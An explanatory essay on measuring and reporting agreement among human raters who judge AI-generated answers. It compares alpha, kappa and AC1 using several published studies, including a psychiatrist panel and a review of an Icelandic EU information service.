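Having annotators rate the same items again costs little, and *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends it to help explain why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such repeat ratings in only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers. One researcher they interviewed did not know of anyone ever collecting them.

A team could slip 50 earlier answers, unmarked, into a later batch. If a physician repeated 41 of the 50 ratings, the 95% confidence interval would be about 69% to 90%, which is narrow enough to tell a consistent rater from an erratic one. There is no accepted rule for how long to wait, but if the gap is too short, physicians may remember their first ratings and appear more consistent than they are.

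### Comparing averages and cross-tables

A consistently stricter rater gives lower scores but ranks the answers in much the same order. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams doing creative work with and without generative AI, four raters scored all 148 submissions. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero. Yet their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which work was better.

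Alpha can fall below zero even if two raters order the answers identically. Suppose a lenient physician gives a 4 to five answers and a 5 to five others, while a strict colleague gives the same answers 2 and 3. Their scores always differ by two points, so the average squared gap is 4. For the gap expected by chance, alpha pools all 20 scores and pairs them at random. Many of these pairs contain two scores from the same physician, which are never more than a point apart, so the average squared gap is only 2.63. The result is:

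alpha = 1 − 4 / 2.63 = −0.52

Subtracting each physician's average from their scores removes every gap and raises alpha to 1. With two raters and a constant gap, alpha turns negative once the gap exceeds about twice the standard deviation of either rater's scores. A negative alpha therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one rater scores high where the other scores low.

A cross-table counts how often each combination of two raters' scores occurs, so it gives more detail than averages. If one rater is consistently stricter, nearly all the mismatches fall on one side of the diagonal. If the boundary between two neighbouring levels is unclear, mismatches cluster where one rater chose one level and the other rater chose the other. Mismatches caused by slips are scattered across the table.

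#### Adjusting for strictness

When every rater rates every answer, as in *Too Late to Prune*, constant differences in the raters' strictness do not affect comparisons between teams. But when different people rate different answers, an answer may score badly only because it went to a strict rater.

In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate each of 4,068 claims from AI answers to veterinary questions. The annotators, drawn from a pool of practising vets, students and recent graduates, scored from 1 to 5 how much harm a claim could do if it were wrong. Alpha was only 0.467. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each claim's harm potential and the thresholds at which each rater moves from a 1 to a 2, from a 2 to a 3, and so on. A claim's final score is the one expected from a rater with average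 thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) use the same family of models in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*.

Kartáč and colleagues found that the raters' thresholds differed substantially, and they conclude that the raters used the scale differently rather than inconsistently. The thresholds are evidence that the raters used the scale differently, but showing that each rater was consistent would require each of them to rate the same items more than once.

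Differences in strictness sometimes explain little of the disagreement between raters. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI systems on health conversations. In these, 186 physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria, and at least one dissented in 22.5% of cases. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as disagreement about individual cases plus random error. This overstates the disagreement. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad replies.

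Their most useful result is that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was. Raters can apparently agree that a question has no settled answer, but disagree about what to assume when they know too little about a patient.

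### Asking for reasons

Written reasons can show that raters who gave different answers didn't actually disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed the cases where their answers differed. They had originally chosen identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers they considered equally right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, which usually meant that annotators had interpreted the comment differently but accepted one another's reading as valid. Physicians could differ in the same way on a form that asks for an answer's main fault, if one names the ibuprofen and another names the missing advice to see a doctor.

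Giving reasons also helps raters find their own mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, explained each choice, and later judged whether the explanations were valid. Alpha was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after they checked their own explanations, and 0.69 after they checked one another's. The rise to 0.50 is the stronger evidence, since annotators had little reason to reject a choice they still believed in. Removing labels that colleagues reject is almost bound to raise agreement, so the later rise to 0.69 is weak evidence.

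Rater error is probably not the main cause of disagreement when people compare AI answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two large collections of such comparisons. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

What counts as an error depends on whose standard the analyst uses, though. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) compared labels with the group's consensus and then with each annotator's own view of the right answer. Annotators were more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous texts, but less likely to think their own labels were wrong.

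### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods. They wrote messages that people with mental health problems might send to an AI system, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the person described them. Four models, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, answered 90 messages each. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 responses alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written which response.

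| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
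| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every intraclass correlation was poor by the usual guidelines, and the raters disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. The three scores were on average 0.60 points from their mean for responses to suicidal messages and 0.46 points for responses about ADHD (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.26). The raters disagreed as much about responses on hallucinations as about those on suicide. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an AI system should be. The difference between suicide and ADHD is only about 0.14 points, but a team can't assume that experts will agree more when the stakes are higher.

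#### What the negative alpha means

Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 for boundaries. The positive ICC of 0.087 shows that the psychiatrists had a weak tendency to put the responses in the same order, but the gap of 1.69 points between A's average and C's pulled alpha down to −0.203. The negative alpha therefore does not mean, as Jafari and colleagues conclude, that when one rater scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. Based on the published figures, the ICC would have been roughly 0.2 to 0.3 if it had ignored differences in level. Differences in strictness thus explain the negative alpha and a good part of the low ICC, but agreement would have been poor even without them.

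C gave almost every response a 2 for boundaries, so we would expect about 157 twos among 170 responses picked at random. In the cross-table, C gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 responses that A scored 4, which is only slightly more.

C was not consistently strict either. C's averages were the lowest for boundaries and empathy but the highest for both harm factors. Jafari and colleagues take those high scores to mean that C saw the most harm, and cite this as evidence of a consistent outlook. But on the scale printed with the paper, 5 means "no foreseeable harm", so C saw the least. C's scores still fit a coherent view, that the responses were safe but cold and short on disclaimers. However, a single correction for strictness across all factors would make C's harm scores worse.

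#### Principle or wording

After rating the responses, each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. A said they always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. When rating boundaries, C gave high scores only to responses that reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

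Jafari and colleagues conclude from this that the differences are principled, that further calibration would only produce conformity, and that averages erase the experts' real views. The boundaries scale illustrates the last point. If A gives a response a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which on the form means a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor", even if neither psychiatrist found one.

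But the form probably caused part of the split. Its level 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that recommends professional care and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither level. C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and A on the good advice.

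Three yes-or-no questions would remove the gap:

- Does the response say that it comes from an AI or that it is not a professional?
- Does it recommend professional care where the situation calls for it?
- Does it diagnose or prescribe?

A and C would probably agree almost perfectly on the first question, since a psychiatrist can record that a statement is present without believing it should be. They would still disagree in principle about whether every response needs one, but the organisation that sets the standard can decide that once, rather than leaving psychiatrists to decide it for each of 360 responses. Disagreement about empathy looks harder to resolve this way, because no short list of statements makes a reply warm.

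Three raters are also too few to establish that their outlooks caused the disagreement. Only one rater held each outlook, so the effect of C's emphasis on culture can't be separated from the effect of C's other habits. The researchers interviewed the raters after the scoring and looked for explanations of the patterns they had found, but people can construct a consistent philosophy to fit scores they have already given. Nobody rated a response twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement was plain inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the lack of repeat ratings, and they recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before they start. With several experts of each outlook, a team could then check whether experts who share an outlook agree with each other more than with the rest.

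### Letting raters change their minds

A team that shows raters each other's reasons will usually want to let them revise their ratings. An experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that some raters give way much more readily than others. Experts and an AI judge had each marked irrelevant paragraphs in AI-written research reports. The experts had picked some of the questions behind the reports as close to their field, and had written others themselves on subjects they knew intimately.

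From each group, the researchers took the ten questions on which the experts' and the judge's overall scores differed most. This gave 20 reports with 151 disagreements about relevance. For each disagreement, the expert saw the judge's reasoning, if there was any, and chose to keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the matter subjective.

Experts insisted on their own verdict in only 15–17% of disagreements, both on their own questions and on questions close to their field. They switched to the AI's verdict more often on questions close to their field, while they were more likely to call the disagreement subjective on their own questions. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 disagreements as independent even though they came from only 20 reports and at most five people.

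Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to depth of expertise. Having written the question may matter as much, because whoever wrote it knows what it was meant to ask and is especially well placed to judge relevance. In either case, revision raises agreement most among the raters with the least basis for defending their original verdicts, and this experiment doesn't show whether their new verdicts were better. In the DeepFact study, the researchers could check the specialists' verdicts, which mostly improved after the specialists read an AI system's reasons.

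Revised ratings help a team decide what to do with an answer, and the way raters revise suggests why they disagreed. A rater who switches after learning a fact either lacked expertise or made a slip, while one who calls the matter subjective probably has a different standard. The form should let raters mark a disagreement as subjective, because if they can only keep or switch their rating, they will sometimes switch over a matter of taste. A team that suspects raters are merely deferring can include a few cases in which the opposing verdict is known to be wrong and count how many raters adopt it.

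### Choosing the remedy

If the raters' reasons show that they read a rule differently, the team should rewrite the category and test the new wording on fresh answers. If the reasons show that raters assumed different patients, better wording won't help. The team has to supply the missing facts, tell raters what to assume, or let them mark the answer as impossible to judge.

Retraining is appropriate when raters disagree because of slips or misunderstandings. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tended to see annotation errors as honest mistakes caused by tiredness or shortcuts such as scanning for keywords. If they are right, shorter sessions may help as much as more instruction.

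Adjusting for strictness is reasonable when a rater scores consistently higher or lower than the others but ranks the answers in a similar order. Each quality needs its own adjustment, as psychiatrist C's scores show. Adjusting also moves every rater's scores to the level of the average rater, who may be too lenient. This does no harm when a team is ranking systems, but a team that withdraws every answer below a certain score still has to decide how strict to be.

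Adding raters reduces the effect of slips on the average score. It helps with gaps in expertise only if the new raters have the missing knowledge, such as a pharmacist for questions about drugs. It does not resolve differences in standards. If half of all psychiatrists think like A and half like C, a panel of a hundred will produce a very precise average score that almost none of them would agree with.

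In that case the team should report the views separately. The published counts and A's average imply that A gave 232 of the 360 responses (64%) a 4 or 5 for boundaries, while C gave at most 28 (8%) a score that high. Those two figures, with a sentence explaining each standard, are more useful to readers than the overall average of 3.16. Anyone who needs a single figure can choose one standard and say which it is. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is also a policy choice, though nobody has made it consciously.

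Reporting each rater's results separately also shows which conclusions depend on the choice of rater. In *Too Late to Prune*, all four raters scored submissions from the early "search" condition above those from the later "selection" condition, by 0.24 to 0.72 standard deviations, so that finding holds whichever rater a reader trusts. But one rater's scores differed little between AI and no AI, so a reader who shares that rater's standard has much less reason to think that AI mattered.

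## Reporting reliability and judging a published figure

Many papers report reliability in a single sentence, such as "the raters reached almost perfect agreement (AC1 = 0.92)". Readers cannot tell from this how many answers two people rated, how often either of them used the rare category, or whether they had discussed the answers before rating them.

### What to report

Medicine has had a checklist for this since 2011, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Most of its 15 items concern methods and interpretation, according to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. They include who the raters were and how the researchers sampled both the raters and the things rated. *Inter-Rater Reliability in Pre-Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a plan for a systematic review, adapts the checklist to judge other people's studies. It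 also asks whether raters worked independently and what happened to missing or indeterminate ratings. For ratings of long answers, the essential items are these:

| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The categories, their definitions and any levels merged later | Judge whether the ratings capture the quality they are supposed to |
| Who the raters were, how they trained, and what they knew about the source of each answer | Decide whether other raters would be likely to give similar ratings |
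| How many answers had two ratings, and how the team chose them | Judge whether these answers represent the rest |
| The full table of counts, with missing ratings | Calculate any other measure |
| Percent agreement, and agreement on each category | Notice disagreement about a rare category |
| One coefficient chosen beforehand, with its interval | Rule out a choice made to flatter the raters |
| A second coefficient with a different baseline | See how much the result depends on the baseline |
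| Whether the figures come from before or after discussion | Tell independent agreement from persuasion |

All of this fits into about 100 words. The numbers in this model statement are invented:

> We drew 400 answers at random from 2,000. Two physicians independently rated each one as harmless or harmful, without knowing which system wrote it. Both chose harmless for 352 and harmful for 20; only the first chose harmful for 16, and only the second for 12. They agreed on 93% of answers. When one chose harmful, the other agreed 59% of the time, compared with 96% when one chose harmless. Cohen's kappa, the main measure in our plan, was 0.55 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.70). AC1 was 0.92, but random ratings in the same proportions would give 0.82. All figures use the ratings made before any discussion.

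The definitions of "harmless" and "harmful" can go in an appendix. A reader who prefers another coefficient can calculate it from the four counts. For example, fixed-baseline kappa is 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86.

The report should say how the team calculated the interval. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), the researchers used a bootstrap. They drew 104 reviews with replacement from the 104 that the raters had classified, recalculated kappa, and repeated this 5,000 times. They note that the interval applies only to these reviews, which they had picked deliberately, so it does not show how well people would agree on app reviews in general.

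When most ratings fall in one category, it's more useful to report two measures that are likely to differ, and explain why they do, than to check that two measures agree. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends two or more measures, which "should point in the same direction", but with such one-sided ratings this is a poor test because whether they do depends largely on which two the team picks.

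Reporting the number of items matters most when the sample is small. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports it alongside percent agreement, kappa and AC1, all calculated from the ratings made before the annotators resolved their disagreements. One row gives 85.7% agreement on 14 items, with an AC1 of 0.835 and a kappa of 0. Neither coefficient is much use on so few items, but because the table includes the item count, a reader can work out that the annotators agreed on 12 items and that the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 60% to 96%.

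### Why verbal labels do not carry over

Landis and Koch call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Other schemes set different boundaries, so a coefficient of 0.76 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Altman's and "excellent" on Fleiss's.

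Applying labels made for kappa to another coefficient is arbitrary and misleading. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give an extreme example. Suppose two physicians each mark 10 of 100 answers harmful, but never the same one. They agree on 80 answers, the fewest possible when each uses "harmful" ten times. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which would count as "substantial" agreement under the labels made for kappa.

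Vach and Gerke found this use of the labels as early as 2013, in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of clinicians in Thailand. One pair's ratings for schizoid personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Both coefficients used the same ratings, so the better label is not evidence that the clinicians agreed more closely.

Fixed-baseline kappa has the same problem. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) reports it as Brennan and Prediger's kappa and interprets it with Landis and Koch's labels. With two categories, agreement of about 80% counts as "substantial", and random raters can reach that level when one category is common enough.

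The same value can get different labels even under coefficients that are usually close, such as quadratic weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation that counts differences in raters' average scores as disagreement. James notes that researchers in psychology and medicine often require an intraclass correlation above 0.75 before they call reliability strong. By that standard, 0.70 falls short as an intraclass correlation, although it would be called "substantial" as a kappa.

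Gwet does apply the labels to AC1, but with a stricter rule. CRAN's *irrCAC-benchmarking*, Gwet's guide to a software package for these coefficients, gives an example with an AC1 of 0.775 and a standard error of 0.143. The coefficient is in the "substantial" range, but the estimated probability that the true value is at least "substantial" is only 88%. Gwet requires more than 95%, so the example is labelled only "moderate". This rule makes small studies less likely to get high labels by chance, but it doesn't help with skew.

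A minimum value makes more sense if it is based on how the ratings will be used. In the model statement, the two physicians gave 68 "harmful" ratings between them, and the other physician disagreed with 28 of these. If one physician's rating were enough to withdraw an answer, a colleague would object to about two in five withdrawals. That might be acceptable for a free information service that can easily write another answer, but not for a study that publishes a list of dangerous answers. The labels "moderate" for the kappa of 0.55 and "almost perfect" for the AC1 of 0.92 don't help with this decision.

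### Choosing the coefficient after seeing the results

In *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) applied coefficients from a single software package to four data sets. In one, an artificial example, four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies from 1 to 6. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, Krippendorff's alpha 0.10, the intraclass correlation 0.16 and the average correlation between raters 0.24. Finn's coefficient, which assumes that chance ratings would spread evenly over the whole scale, was 0.92. Depending on the coefficient, agreement on the same ratings could be called anything from "slight" to "almost perfect".

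Some of this spread is legitimate, because the coefficients measure different things. But a team that calculates all of them before choosing which to report can nearly always find a respectable reason to prefer a high one.

In a milder and probably more common version, the team calculates kappa for every quality, reports it where it is high, and switches to AC1 where it is low, citing the kappa paradox. Suppose the pilot's balanced set of ratings had been for clarity and its mostly harmless set for harmlessness. The team would report a kappa of 0.88 for clarity and an AC1 of 0.935 for harmlessness. Readers would conclude that the physicians rated harmlessness at least as reliably as clarity, although kappa for harmlessness was only 0.22. The team's stated reason would be true, since the harmlessness ratings were heavily skewed, but the team looked for a reason to switch only after seeing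 a low kappa.

A rule that depends on the category shares avoids this. For example, the plan could make agreement on "harmful" the main measure for any quality with fewer than 10% of ratings in the rare category, regardless of kappa. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* also says that researchers must discuss the statistical analysis before a study starts, partly so that they collect enough data for it.

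If the main round contains far fewer harmful answers than the pilot suggested, the planned kappa may be too unstable to use. The team should still report it, along with the statistic that replaces it, and say when and why it made the change.

### Recovering counts that a paper leaves out

Published studies often give percent agreement and kappa without the counts. With two raters and two categories, a reader can usually recover them approximately. First find the share of all ratings that are in the rare category:

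rare share × (1 − rare share) = (1 − percent agreement) / (2 × (1 − kappa))

Every split answer contributes one rare rating out of two, so half the split share comes off to leave the answers that both raters put in the rare category:

share both put in it = rare share − (1 − percent agreement) / 2

The formulas are exact for Fleiss' kappa, and close for Cohen's kappa if the raters used each category about as often as each other. In the model statement, 0.07 / (2 × 0.45) is 0.078, which gives a rare share of 0.085. Subtracting 0.035 leaves 0.05, or 20 of the 400 answers, as the statement reports. Rounding matters when the rare share is very small, so the result is best treated as a rough count.

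### Auditing a review of an Icelandic information service

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Evrópuvefurinn, a public service run by the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. An AI system answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Reviewers judged the answers on seven yes-or-no criteria.

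The abstract describes the reviewers as five domain experts. The methods section adds that they were social science students whom the team chose for their background in European affairs. One was at bachelor's level, three were at master's level and one was working on a PhD. They may well have been good judges of such answers, but many readers of the abstract will have imagined more senior reviewers.

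The reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and any two reviewers shared between 11 and 22 answers. The reviewers could not see one another's verdicts, so the agreement figures come from before any discussion. The appendix gives percent agreement and three coefficients for each criterion, but no counts or intervals.

The next table shows six of the criteria. The pass rates combine the published rates for archive and web answers. The random-rater column shows the AC1 expected if raters passed answers at those rates without reading them.

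| Criterion | Pass rate, all evaluations | Percent agreement | AC1 | AC1, random raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scope | 87% | 87.8% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| No hallucinations | 84% | 73.5% | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Language quality | 83% | 77.2% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Factually accurate | 75% | 75.6% | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Answers the question | 66% | 65.9% | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
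| Publishable with minor edits | 58% | 63.0% | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Einarsson and colleagues use AC1 as their headline measure because it is robust when most verdicts fall in one category. They conclude that the judgements "held up under chance correction", with AC1 ranging from 0.83 for scope to 0.29 for whether an answer was publishable. But the criteria rank in almost the same order by AC1 as by pass rate. Reviewers also look much more reliable about hallucinations than about publishability when measured by AC1, while kappa gives the opposite order.

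#### What the negative kappa implies

Suppose first that each of the 82 answers had exactly two reviewers. At 73.5% agreement on "no hallucinations", they disagreed on about 22 answers. Each disagreement includes one failing verdict, so together they account for about 22 failing verdicts, or 11 for each reviewer if the two were equally strict.

Kappa is negative only if the reviewers failed the same answer less often than they would have by chance. If they had both failed the same two answers, each would have failed 13 in total, and chance would produce 13 × 13 / 82 = 2.06 shared failures, so kappa would be just below 0. If they had both failed the same three, chance would produce 14 × 14 / 82 = 2.39, and kappa would be positive. So they both failed the same answer at most twice among the 82, or about 2% of the time.

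The true number of shared failures is probably 0 or 1. With none, kappa would be about −0.15, but the published value is −0.21. Kappa could not be that low if each of the 82 answers had exactly two reviewers, so some must have had more. The totals confirm this. There were 551 evaluations of 449 answers, and one each for the other 367 leaves 184 for these 82, which is 20 more than two each. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for unequal numbers of reviewers, was −0.14, close to the value expected with no shared failures.

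When one reviewer found a hallucination, the other almost never did, so the ratings contain no sign that the reviewers were recognising the same hallucinations. They don't show that the reviewers systematically disagreed either, because two people who each failed 11 of 82 answers at random would have no failures in common nearly one time in five.

#### Whether skew explains it

Einarsson and colleagues attribute the negative kappa to the kappa paradox, writing that reviewers judged nearly all the answers free of hallucinations. This skew does make kappa sensitive to a few ratings, since it would have been close to 0 if reviewers had agreed on one or two failures.

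Yet the pass rate was 84%, so about one verdict in six was a fail, and the 22 disagreements exceed the roughly 19 expected by chance. The scope criterion is stronger evidence against the explanation, because its kappa was 0.50, the highest of the seven, even though its pass rate was slightly higher, at 87%. The formulas above imply that reviewers failed about seven of the same answers on scope, when fewer than two would be expected by chance. Skew of this size therefore did not prevent a respectable kappa when reviewers recognised the same faults.

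The wording of the hallucination criterion may be part of the problem. When the archive had no material on a question, the system usually said so and declined to answer. Reviewers failed archive answers for hallucinations more often than web answers, but the difference disappeared among answers that addressed the question. Some reviewers therefore seem to have failed the declined answers, although saying that information is missing is hardly a hallucination, and others may have passed them. A "not applicable" option would have prevented these disagreements, and calculating agreement separately for the declined answers would show whether they caused many of the disagreements.

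#### What the review can still support

Reviewers agreed more closely on whether an answer's sources were relevant, which is closer to the paper's subject. They agreed on 75.6% of answers, with a kappa of 0.49. AC1 was 0.53 for this criterion and 0.66 for hallucinations, so a reader who looked only at AC1, the headline measure, would wrongly trust the hallucination ratings more.

Whether an answer was publishable matters most to the service, and the two coefficients for that decision are close, at 0.29 and 0.22. Reviewers gave the same verdict 63% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance, so one student's approval is weak evidence that another would approve the answer. A second reader before publication would be worth the cost, which was about €10 per review.

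Einarsson and colleagues handle most of this carefully. They call the agreement analysis exploratory and its coefficients indicative, report kappa and alpha alongside AC1, and recommend a larger study with planned overlap between reviewers.

They are most careful about their main result, that 35% of the reviewed web answers cited at least one source that a reviewer flagged as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, which they consider too few to estimate reliability, so they present the flags as individual judgements. The 35% also depends on how many people read each answer. If reviewers object to different sources, adding a second reader for every answer would raise the percentage, even though the sources would be no worse.
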